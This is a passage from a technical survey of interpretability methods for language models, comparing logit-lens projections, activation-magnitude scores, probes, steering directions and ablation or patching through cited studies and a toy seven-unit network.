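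SAE features can be projected the same way, with the feature's direction f_j in place of v_j. A feature whose highest tokens are "Food" and "food" gets the label "food". But this method labels only some features. Gurnee and colleagues projected SAE features through the J-lens and measured how concentrated each projection was on a few tokens. After setting aside features that simply precede a particular word, they found concentrated projections for at most about 15% of the dictionary in any layer. Many of the remaining features had bookkeeping roles. One responded to the first digit of a page range in academic citations, but its top tokens were unrelated to citations or digits. An incoherent list of tokens is therefore weak evidence that a feature is meaningless.

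### From "projects to a token" to "promotes a token"

Almost by definition, a component's direct effect is to promote whatever token its output projects to, because the logit is a sum of such projections. This holds even in a model whose middle layers use a different set of directions, but there the direct effect may be a small and unrepresentative part of what the component does.

A head's direct logit attribution can differ from its effect on the output when a later component removes what the head wrote. Suppose an early head adds 3 to the logit of "Mary", and a head in a later layer reads this output and writes its exact opposite. Direct logit attribution gives the first head +3 and the second −3. If a researcher removes the first head, the second has nothing to cancel and writes nothing, so the logit doesn't change. The first head therefore had no net effect on the logit, though layers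 between the two heads may have used its output.

Janiak and colleagues found this in a small four-layer transformer, where later heads consistently erase an earlier head's output. They describe it as memory management, since the residual stream has limited room and clearing a direction makes it available again. Their example shows that a single attribution score can mislead when read by itself. Listing all the scores for the same token would show the cancellation, but a large negative score could equally come from a head that suppresses the token for another reason.

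Projections of layer states can show a token's probability rising and then falling across layers. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies prompts that tell a model not to use a certain word. When the model avoids the word, the word's probability under the logit lens peaks around layer 25 of 28 and then drops, but when the model uses it, the probability keeps climbing. Projections that stopped at layer 25 would suggest a violation in both cases. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies the lens twice in each layer, before the attention heads and before the MLP, to narrow down where such a drop happens.

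A more common problem is components that act only through later ones. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which can make a model perform a task such as giving antonyms. Each vector is the model's average state on prompts with examples of the task minus its average state on prompts without them. Adding the vector to the model's state often steers it very well, but even vectors that steered with more than 90% accuracy projected to incoherent tokens. This makes sense because the same vector has to work for both "hot" and "tall", so it can't point to any one answer.

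Nadaf also checked whether the logit lens could find the right answer in the unsteered model. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and six models, steering worked but the lens failed at every layer. The reverse happened in only three. Steering worked best in layers 2 to 8, whereas answers became readable in layers 28 to 32. A simplified tuned lens closed only one of 14 such gaps, but it could only rescale and shift each coordinate, so it could not have undone a rotation. A small nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the 10 cases, so in those five the information was present in a form that projection onto the vocabulary doesn't reveal. The other five remain unexplained.

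The seven-unit network has exactly the same blind spot. On the main input, F = b + d + 4m, so the direct contributions are 4 for m, 3 for d and 2 for b, which add up to 9. The other four units score zero. Unit b scores 2 although it has the same value on both inputs. Unit c scores zero, yet giving it its contrast value of 0 would lower F by 3. Units e1 and e2 also score zero, though together they produce the whole contribution of m. Of the four units that score zero, only a plays no part in computing F.

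## Magnitude of weights and activations

Size is the signal that takes the least computation to measure. A researcher runs the model on some text, records how large each component's values are, and keeps the components with the largest values. This requires no target and no backward pass (the extra computation that yields gradients), and weights can be scored without any text. The method assumes, as Zhang and colleagues state, that internal elements with larger numerical values often have more influence on the computation.

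"Size" covers several measurements. In the table, n_j is a neuron's activation, k_j and v_j are its input and output weights, r_l is the residual stream entering layer l, r′_l is the same state on a contrast input, and A_ij is the attention weight from position i to position j. Double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

| Form | Score | Typical use |
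|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | ‖k_j‖ or ‖v_j‖ | Finding outlier weights without running the model |
| Activation size | Mean or maximum of the absolute value of n_j | Finding the most active neurons or features |
| Firing frequency | Share of tokens with n_j > 0 | Finding neurons that respond to one kind of text |
| Selectivity | Mean of n_j on dataset A − mean of n_j on dataset B | Finding neurons for a style, such as positive reviews |
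| Attention mass | Sum of A_ij over a chosen set of tokens j, averaged over i | Finding heads that attend to image tokens |
| Distance between inputs | ‖r_l − r′_l‖ | Finding layers where two prompts diverge |
| Distance between layers | ‖r_(l+1) − r_l‖ | Finding layers that change little and may be redundant |

Because a layer only adds to the stream, the distance between consecutive states is the length of what that layer wrote. The distance between inputs, however, can persist many layers after its cause. If layer 5 writes something different for the two prompts, the difference carries into later layers.

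To explain a behavior with any of these scores, a researcher must assume that a large value means the relevant property is present and that the model uses that property. In *MICLIP*, a study of vision models, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) combine these two assumptions into the "activation-magnitude assumption" and reject it.

### Differences of scale

Sizes are comparable only on a common scale, which neurons may not share. Suppose a neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If we multiply its input weights by ten and divide its output weights by ten, its activation is ten times larger whenever it fires, but it writes the same vector and the model's outputs are identical. This rescaling changes neither how often the neuron fires nor the length of the vector it writes, which is |n_j|‖v_j‖.

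Scores can also change with depth. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each neuron by multiplying its activation by how well its output weights line up with its layer's total output. These scores grow so much toward the end of the model that late neurons would dominate a single ranking across all layers, so *RACE* ranks neurons within each layer and takes the same number from each.

### Neurons that fire for one language

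Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, built a selectivity score from firing frequency. They ran models on Wikipedia text in up to seven languages, with 100 million tokens for each. For every neuron they computed p_k, the share of tokens in language k on which its activation was above zero. They then divided by the total, so that the values add up to 1, and took the entropy:

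q_k = p_k / (p_1 + p_2 + …)

LAPE = −(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + …)

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low when a neuron fires mostly in one or two languages. With three languages, a neuron that fires on 80% of French tokens and 10% of tokens in each of the others scores 0.64, using natural logarithms. A neuron that fires equally often in all three scores 1.10, the maximum.

A neuron that fires on 0.8%, 0.1% and 0.1% of tokens also has an entropy of 0.64, although it almost never fires. Tang and colleagues exclude such neurons by requiring a firing probability above the 95th percentile of all firing probabilities in at least one language. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, that cutoff was 0.515. They kept the passing neurons with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of the model's total, or about 23,000. English had only 836, while each of the other six languages had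 roughly 5,000 to 6,000. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out that one neuron can count toward several languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) warns that the result depends heavily on the two thresholds.

The selected neurons affect the output. When Tang and colleagues set the Chinese neurons to zero, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10, while its rating of the Vietnamese answers barely changed. The separation was poorer for related languages. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French rating from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as much as zeroing the French neurons. A variant of the score that used mean activation instead of firing frequency produced more interference between languages, perhaps because a few very large values can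 dominate a mean.

It is less clear that these neurons represent languages. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) applied LAPE to the same sentences in their native script and in Latin letters. If LAPE picked out neurons for Hindi, it should have found much the same set in both scripts. But the overlap (units in both sets divided by units in either) was typically below 0.3 across languages, and the romanized sets barely overlapped with the English ones. Shuffling the words in each sentence changed the sets much less, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Unfamiliarity with romanized text doesn't seem to explain the low overlap between scripts, since it persisted in larger models that understood such text better.

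An example from Tang and colleagues fits this reading. When they zeroed the model's Simplified Chinese neurons, it answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. The model could evidently still produce Chinese, though not in the expected script.

### Reasoning features and reasoning words

The same difficulty arises with SAE features for reasoning. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a version of Llama 8B trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words typical of uncertainty, reflection and exploration, which DeepSeek-R1 uses much more often in its reasoning than people do in written solutions. Their ReasonScore measures how far a feature's activity is concentrated around those words:

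ReasonScore_i = near_i · H_i^0.7 − far_i

The term near_i is feature i's average activation over a window from two tokens before each word to three after, divided by the sum of these averages over all features. The term far_i is the same quantity for the rest of the text. H_i is an entropy scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is 0 for a feature that is active near only one of the ten words and 1 for a feature equally active near all of them. High entropy is desirable here, whereas LAPE selects for low entropy.

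Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of 65,536 features, about 200, and narrowed these to 46 by reading examples. They steered the model by adding a feature's direction at twice its maximum activation. Steering with each of seven selected features raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to between 56.7% and 66.7%. The AIME has only 30 problems, so this is a gain of one to four problems. In a preliminary test of all 46 features on a larger set of mathematics problems, nine improved accuracy by at least half a percentage point.

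Ten words define the score, so a feature that only detects hesitant vocabulary could score well. Steering doesn't rule this out, because making a model write "wait" more often may also change how long it works on a problem.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the 100 features whose activations differed most between reasoning and ordinary text, and inserted a few of each feature's top-activating tokens into ordinary text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this alone significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. For the sparse autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues had trained, the share was 77% on mathematics and 59% on general questions.

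For features that passed, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate them. None of the 248 features examined qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Ma and colleagues suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty is partly responsible because it favors keeping one stable cue, such as a recurring word, over the many small variations in how a model reasons.

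This test is strict because the language model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and a feature that tracked reasoning imperfectly could fail. Ma and colleagues also selected their main candidates by the difference in activation, not by ReasonScore. Their results don't refute the claim about the 46 features, but they make vocabulary the more likely explanation until those features pass a similar test.

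### Large values that say little about the input

Some activations are enormous on almost any input. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described these "massive activations", a handful of entries in the residual stream that could be 100,000 times larger than others. They hardly change with the text and act as a fixed bias. The model depends on these values, since setting them to zero destroys its performance while setting them to their average does little harm, but they reveal nothing about a particular prompt. A ranking by maximum activation will put these entries first for almost every behavior, while a selectivity score will tend to cancel them out.

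Shi and colleagues found a related problem in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each kind of object, they picked the five neurons with the largest activations. Zeroing them cut accuracy by 23 points from a baseline of 61%, more than zeroing the neurons chosen by any other method. If these neurons simply represented the object, doubling their activations should have raised accuracy, but it cut accuracy by 8 points. The neurons matter, but perhaps because accuracy depends on their values staying within a certain range. In ResNet-50, an older image model, doubling the activations of neurons chosen the same way raised accuracy by about 2 points, as expected.

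Vector length is similarly weak evidence of which words matter. In *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation*, Ghosh, Datta and colleagues (2026) measured the length of each token's vector in layer 8 of BERT, an early language model, and interpreted it as the token's importance. In "Who is the prime minister of Canada?", "Canada" scored 21.40 and "of" scored 21.38. They report no intervention to test whether such small differences affect the output.

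Ghosh and colleagues prefer vector length to attention weights partly because attention often highlights punctuation, but their own score ranks the question mark second in a question about France. Attention weights are still limited as evidence, because a weight of 0.9 on a token contributes little if the vector the head copies from it is close to zero. A later component may also erase a large contribution, as the heads in Janiak and colleagues' four-layer model do. Attention weights therefore show where a head reads from, but another measurement is needed to tell whether what it reads affects the output.

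Ranking neurons by mean activation can also understate the importance of those that fire rarely. A neuron that reaches 50 on one token in 10,000 and is otherwise zero has a mean activation of 0.005. A neuron that stays at 0.1 has a mean 20 times higher and ranks above it, even if the first neuron determines the answer whenever it fires.

### Entity cells

Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, deal with several of these problems in the ranking itself and then test the result. They looked for single MLP neurons tied to one person, place or other entity, which they call entity cells. They first subtracted each neuron's mean on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation. The resulting z measures how unusual an activation is for that neuron, which removes differences of scale between neurons and layers. They then scored every neuron on prompts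 such as "The role of Donald Trump":

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, but only 12 if the standard deviation is 3. Strong, consistent responses score high, but because the mean is squared, consistently low activations can also score well.

For 99% of 200 well-known entities, the top neuron was in the first six of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers. Yona and colleagues then multiplied each neuron's activation by negative numbers. Setting the Obama neuron to −3 times its normal activation lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

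In the reverse experiment, they replaced the entity's name with "X", gave X an average entity's state, and set the chosen neuron to a value associated with the missing entity. On questions the model could answer with the name present, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time. This fell to 1.8% when they used another entity's neuron or none.

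This is much stronger evidence than the ranking, but it has limits. Multiplying by −3 reverses the neuron's output rather than just removing it, so it isn't a clean test of necessity. The injected value could be up to 200 times as far from average as the entity's usual value, and Yona and colleagues chose the best strength for each entity. As with the feature for unfamiliar names that Che and Li studied, an injection that strong may work through a route the model doesn't normally use. The evidence was also weaker in the other six models.

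A neuron can also be the top neuron for more than one entity. Madrid shares its top neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy shares one with Helen of Troy. The researchers measured activations at the last token of the name, so the neuron may be responding to the shared word. However, the top neuron for Paris was the same across several languages, and the one for the FBI was the same whether the name was abbreviated or written out. Detecting a single string of letters could not explain these results.

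### Size as a first filter

These objections matter less if a researcher uses magnitude only for screening. The shortlist can include unimportant components, as long as it contains most of the important ones and a later test removes the unimportant ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend using magnitude this way.

Wang and colleagues provide some support, as they included mean activation as a simple control alongside more elaborate scores. In a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, they ranked MLP neurons by mean activation on mathematics problems and skipped those that also ranked highly on Wikipedia text. Zeroing the top 1% in each layer lowered accuracy from 86% to 64% on one mathematics test and from 80% to 22% on another, but only from 85% to 81% on a general-knowledge test. The same procedure failed for the output channels of attention layers, where zeroing the selected channels did not lower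 accuracy on the first mathematics test.

A filter can still discard the most important component. In the seven-unit network, ranked by size on the main input, a scores 10, d scores 3, b scores 2 and the others score 1 each. A shortlist of three would include a, which has no effect on F, but omit m, which has the largest effect. Multiplying each value by the gradient of F would reduce a's score to zero. Ranking units by how much their values differ between the two inputs doesn't help much, because a scores 20, d scores 3, and m ties with c, e1 and e2 at 1. A shortlist certain to include m would then have to keep every unit except b.

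## Probes and directions in representation space

A layer can hold information in a pattern across hundreds of entries in its activation vector, none of them large. Ranking the entries by size would miss the pattern, but a probe, which is a predictor that reads the whole vector at once, can detect it.

To train one, a researcher freezes the model, records the vector h at one location for many labeled inputs, and fits the predictor to the labels. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a review is positive, a linear probe computes

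P(yes) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weight vector w and the constant b. The signal is the probe's performance on new inputs. This may be its accuracy or its AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Training the same kind of probe on every layer or head gives a ranking. The inputs have to be new because a layer often has more dimensions than the researcher has examples, and a linear probe can then fit almost any labels, even random ones.

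Representation analysis looks for a direction instead, and the usual choice needs no training:

v = (mean of h over positive examples) − (mean of h over negative examples)

Given a direction v and the activation h at a location, a researcher can score the location observationally by how well v · h separates new examples. They can also intervene with the same v, steering the model by replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and score the location by how much the output changes.

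### Four points and two directions

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions, and a researcher records it on two true and two false statements.

| Statement | h | v · h | w · h |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| B (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| C (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| D (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so the mean difference is v = (2, 0). A linear probe that separates the groups by the widest margin has w = (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from v. The probe classifies all four statements correctly, but the mean difference doesn't because it scores C above B.

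The probe gives the second coordinate as much weight as the first, even though the second has the same values in both groups. Suppose the second coordinate records sentence length, which also affects the first. Subtracting one coordinate from the other removes that effect, so a large probe weight is poor evidence that a coordinate carries the property. The direction v is better for changing a statement's status, because adding it to C gives exactly A and adding it to D gives B. A step along w would also change the length coordinate.

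Marks and Tegmark (2023) argue in *The Geometry of Truth* that if another feature overlaps with the truth direction, a logistic regression probe tilts away from the truth direction to avoid the interference. They found that mean-difference probes generalized about as well as other probes, and that the mean-difference directions had more effect on the model's outputs.

The two directions are the ends of a continuous family:

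w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ v

Here Σ is the covariance within each group, which describes how examples with the same label vary together, and I is the identity matrix. In the example, this gives (4 + λ, −4), which points along the probe when λ is close to zero and along v when λ is very large. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) measured detection and steering along this family of directions in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* They compared directions at equal side effects, measured as disruption of the model's predictions on neutral text.

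Detection was best when λ was around the average variance per dimension, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best with directions much closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. Some directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better, but this advantage shrank or vanished when Sadeghi and Becker used the same kind of text for probing and steering.

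Shafran and Geva (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They calculated how strongly a small step in each direction changes the output, and found that in a typical context sensitivity is concentrated in about 23 to 47 directions out of several thousand. Mean-difference directions overlapped with these more than probe directions did. When they confined probes to the sensitive directions, median steering scores rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes evidently rely partly on patterns that predict the label but have little influence on later layers.

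### Locating with directions

Representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, treats a concept as a direction and reads it from the model's states. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) implements the original method, which doesn't use class means, by pairing recorded vectors at random, scaling each pair's difference to length one, and taking the direction along which these differences vary most. Repeating this at every layer shows where the concept separates best.

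Contrastive activation addition computes the mean difference in activations between prompts that elicit a behavior and prompts that elicit its opposite, then adds it to the residual stream during generation. Researchers can steer one layer at a time, for instance with a positive-minus-negative sentiment vector, to find where steering has the most effect.

The layers where steering works best may not be the ones where probes are most accurate. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) tested both methods on speech recognition models, with the speaker's sex or age as the property. In one test on Whisper, probe accuracy peaked at layer 9 and the benefit of steering peaked at layer 23, and the correlation between the two across layers was 0.004. In HuBERT, with age as the property, the peaks were at layers 13 and 12, and the correlation was 0.64. A probe may therefore narrow the search for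 a good steering layer, but a researcher can't know in advance whether it will.

Directions also work well when another method has first located where to compute them. Marks and Tegmark first patched states between "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and the same sentence about Toronto, each following a prompt that asked for a true-or-false verdict. One group of influential states was at the end of the statement, including its final punctuation. The researchers then computed truth directions there, at layer 15 in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2.

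Task vectors apply the same subtraction to weights:

task vector = W_fine-tuned − W_original

Adding a task vector, the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights, to the original model transfers the learned skill, and scaling the vector adjusts the skill's strength. To locate the skill, a researcher can measure the size of the difference in each layer, or add the difference back one layer at a time and test for the skill. Zhang and colleagues describe a model-merging method that sets a separate coefficient for each layer by comparing the activations of the two versions. But a task vector captures only what training changed. If a model fine-tuned to classify reviews relies on a head that could already detect praise, that head's weights may barely change, and the head will then score close to zero.

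### What the probe has learned

Before concluding that a model uses a property at the location where a probe decodes it, a researcher has to rule out several alternatives. The probe may have learned the task itself, it may be decoding something that only correlates with the property, or the information may be present but later layers may not use it.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the possibility that the probe does the work. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For comparison they built a control task in which every distinct word gets one of the 45 labels at random and keeps it in every sentence. The random labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only succeed by memorizing them. Selectivity is the gap between the two scores:

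selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on part-of-speech tagging and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes tag parts of speech about equally well, but the network can fit arbitrary labels almost as accurately. Limiting it to ten hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by a tenth of a point.

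Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which layer is chosen. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps with both part-of-speech tagging and the control task.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks may be too easy for a fair comparison, because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb but the control always gives it the same label. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that other tests had rated the most selective reached 74% on the control, which would have made it the least selective. The control's labels are random, but they depend on word identity, which a model's vectors do encode. *Information-Theoretic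 Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels using the probe, a measure that reflects the effort of learning as well as the final score.

Later researchers have adapted the control to whatever shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning recover the answer when patched into another run. States at earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

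A selective probe may still detect the wrong property. True statements about cities are usually also probable text, with a correlation of 0.85 in Marks and Tegmark's data. Inserting "not" reverses this relationship. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it makes the sentence false. Training a probe on statements together with their negations therefore helps to separate truth from probability. The direction that separates true statements from false ones can also depend on the topic. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this direction for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the one for "x is smaller than y", while in the 70-billion-parameter model both kinds of statement shared the same direction.

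### Removing the decoded information

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. They trained a linear probe on the final layer of BERT, removed the directions that probe relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

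BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%. All the percentages below are accuracies.

| Property | Probe (most common label) | Directions removed | Words, after removal | Words, after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% (11%) | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech | 92% (32%) | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Named entity | 94% (86%) | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% (59%) | 36 | 94% | 94% |

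Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy did not predict how much damage removing a property would do. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing the start of a phrase did no harm, even though a probe could decode it well.

The drop to 7% for grammatical relations is harder to interpret than it seems. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors leaves only 30, and random removal was almost as destructive. Elazar and colleagues count the property as important, but when they supplied the correct relation as an extra input and retrained the output step, accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the procedure had removed other information as well.

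A model may use a property even if removing it doesn't hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find, and a later nonlinear layer could use what remains.

### AxBench and probes on SAE features

AxBench compares many of these methods on the same concepts. Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models and generated 144 training texts per concept, half of them containing it. They tested detection on new texts, including some designed to mislead by using a related word in another sense. To test steering, they had a language model rate each response from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a method that produced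 the concept in garbled text scored badly.

Methods based on directions, such as the mean difference, were best at detection. Prompting was best at steering, followed by fine-tuning. SAE features were not competitive on either, but the comparison depends on how the features are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used supervised data to help select and label features and came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. At least part of the original gap therefore came from using the wrong features or labels. The detection scores also depend on which tokens are used. AxBench takes the highest score at any token in a text, but Sadeghi and Becker got better separation by reading only the last token, for both of their concepts and in all three models.

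A probe can also take SAE feature activations as input instead of the raw vector. Each weight then belongs to a feature that a researcher can inspect, which makes the probe easier to interpret. But as in the four-point example, a feature can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another. SAEs also add problems of their own. One concept may be split over several features, or a general feature may not activate where a more specific one has absorbed its role. *Mechanist* lists studying these problems among the uses of such probes. A simpler alternative is to rank features by the difference in their mean activation between two sets of texts, which applies the selectivity score for neurons to features. Zhang and colleagues describe how to combine the top features, each weighted by its difference, into a steering vector.

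### What successful steering shows

If adding a direction to a model's activations makes its reviews more positive, the direction is sufficient to change sentiment, but the model may not normally use it to produce positive reviews.

The four-point example shows one reason. Suppose later layers use only the first coordinate. Adding w = (1, −1) then raises the output by 1, so steering along the probe works even though nothing in the model computes the difference between the coordinates. Any direction that overlaps with the one the model uses will have some effect. This may be why results on steering with probes look so inconsistent. In *Don't Ask* (2026), an outside model judged the response steered toward the intended state to be closer to it in 63% to 97% of comparisons, above chance for every model and concept. A partly correct direction could pass that test and still have a much weaker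 effect than the mean difference.

A probe that can read a property does not always provide a way to control it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict whether an answer would be correct, then tried seven ways of steering the model with this signal, including the probe's weights and the mean difference. The outputs changed, but not as intended. The evaluations were small, but the failure is plausible, because a state can reflect that a calculation is going well without causing it to go well.

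Steering can also affect a model's answers just by disturbing the model. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward "I don't know" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that varied when they asked the model repeatedly, the share that became "I don't know" rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect produced rises of 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of the effect was specific to the direction. But for wrong answers that the model gave consistently, the share rose by only 5, 4 and 2 points. Stronger steering in a random direction also affected unstable answers more than consistent ones, so the difference between the two kinds of error reflects the answers more than the direction.

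To show that a model normally uses a direction, we need evidence from the values the direction takes on ordinary inputs. One test is to keep the intervention within that range. When Che and Li did this with the feature for unfamiliar names, the effect almost disappeared. Another test is to remove the direction and see whether the behavior weakens. Jin and Harrasse, in *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, describe experiments that both add and remove a direction, defined as the mean difference in activations between questions that need reasoning, such as "What is (5+2)*3?", and questions that need recall, such as the capital of the USA. Their reasoning examples all involve calculation, so even if both tests succeed, the direction might concern arithmetic more than reasoning in general.

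Failing to promote a concept with one fixed vector is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept, because the best direction can differ between contexts. Shafran and Geva estimated this direction separately in each context, and in most models the results for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

In the seven-unit network, a probe on any single unit except b could tell the two inputs apart perfectly, so accuracy can't rank the other six. Ranking them by separation, like ranking them by size, puts the unused unit a first. Steering seems to support this ranking even though a has no effect on F. The mean difference over the five upstream units is (20, 0, 1, 1, 1), which points almost entirely along a, and adding it on the contrast input raises F from 2 to 9. F still rises to 9 when the 20 is left out, and it stays at 2 when only the 20 is added.

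## Causal intervention by ablation and patching

Steering tests whether adding a vector to a model's activations changes its output. Ablation and patching similarly test one component at a time and score each by how much the output changes. Zhang and colleagues call this approach the gold standard for locating a behavior because it measures a component's effect on the output, while other signals may only correlate with the output.

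To score a component, a researcher runs the model, overwrites the component's output o with another value õ, and lets all later layers compute as usual:

effect of o = F(with o set to õ) − F(with o unchanged)

F is the target, such as a logit difference. If F falls, the component was supporting the behavior on that input, and if F rises, the component was suppressing it. The formula does not specify õ, and much of the difficulty with these methods comes from choosing it.

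### The replacement value

Zero ablation sets o to zero. A head may write nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers may depend on it, so zeroing the head removes that constant along with whatever the head contributes to the task. Mean ablation replaces o with its average over a dataset, which keeps the constant and removes only what varies between inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's value on some other input, so õ is a value the component actually takes. The result depends on which input the researcher draws, so the researcher needs to average over several.

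Activation patching also takes õ from another run, but the researcher deliberately chooses the contrast input. Putting contrast values into the main run shows which components the behavior needs, while putting main values into the contrast run shows which components can restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these noising and denoising, although neither requires random noise.

The seven-unit network gives different scores for each choice. In the table, the first three columns of numbers show how far F falls from 9 in the main run, and the last shows how far it rises from 2 in the contrast run. The mean is the average over the two inputs.

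| Unit | Zero, main run | Mean, main run | Contrast value, main run | Main value, contrast run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| d | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| m | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| e1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| e2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| e1 and e2 together | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Unit a now scores 0 in every column, as it should. Unit b scores 2 under zero ablation because zeroing it removes its contribution to F, but it scores 0 in the other columns because its value is the same on both inputs.

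Because e1 and e2 are redundant, removing one doesn't change the output, removing both lowers it by 4, and then restoring either one raises it by 4. Mean ablation shows no effect even when applied to both units, because their means of 0.5 add up to 1, which is enough to keep m at its maximum.

The drops in F under zero ablation add up to 12, although F is only 9, because c acts through d and the sum counts the same 3 points twice. Path patching lets a changed value reach only one chosen later component, so a researcher can use it to check whether c affects F through d or by another route.

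Restoring components is a more sensitive test than removing them when the components are redundant, but a less sensitive one when a behavior needs several components at once, as with an AND gate.

How much the choice between zero and mean ablation matters depends on the model. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*, tested both on seven models and 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ablated the 1% of residual-stream coordinates whose size differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, then measured how often the model still preferred the grammatical sentence. The accuracy drops from the two ablations correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. Average activations in the five models are very close to zero, which makes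 the two ablations nearly identical, so the high correlations don't show that the choice is harmless in other models.

A large drop in performance is weak evidence about the chosen components unless ablating a random set of the same size does much less damage. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues zeroed the selected 1% of coordinates, accuracy fell by 7.61 percentage points on average, against 1.68 for random coordinates. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.88 and 5.82 points, so the difference shrank from about 6 points to 2. It also shrank when they zeroed 5% of coordinates instead of 1%, with drops of 15.17 and 12.72 points.

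### Causal tracing of a fact

The best-known use of patching is a search for the place where a model recalls facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt and the researcher saves every hidden state.
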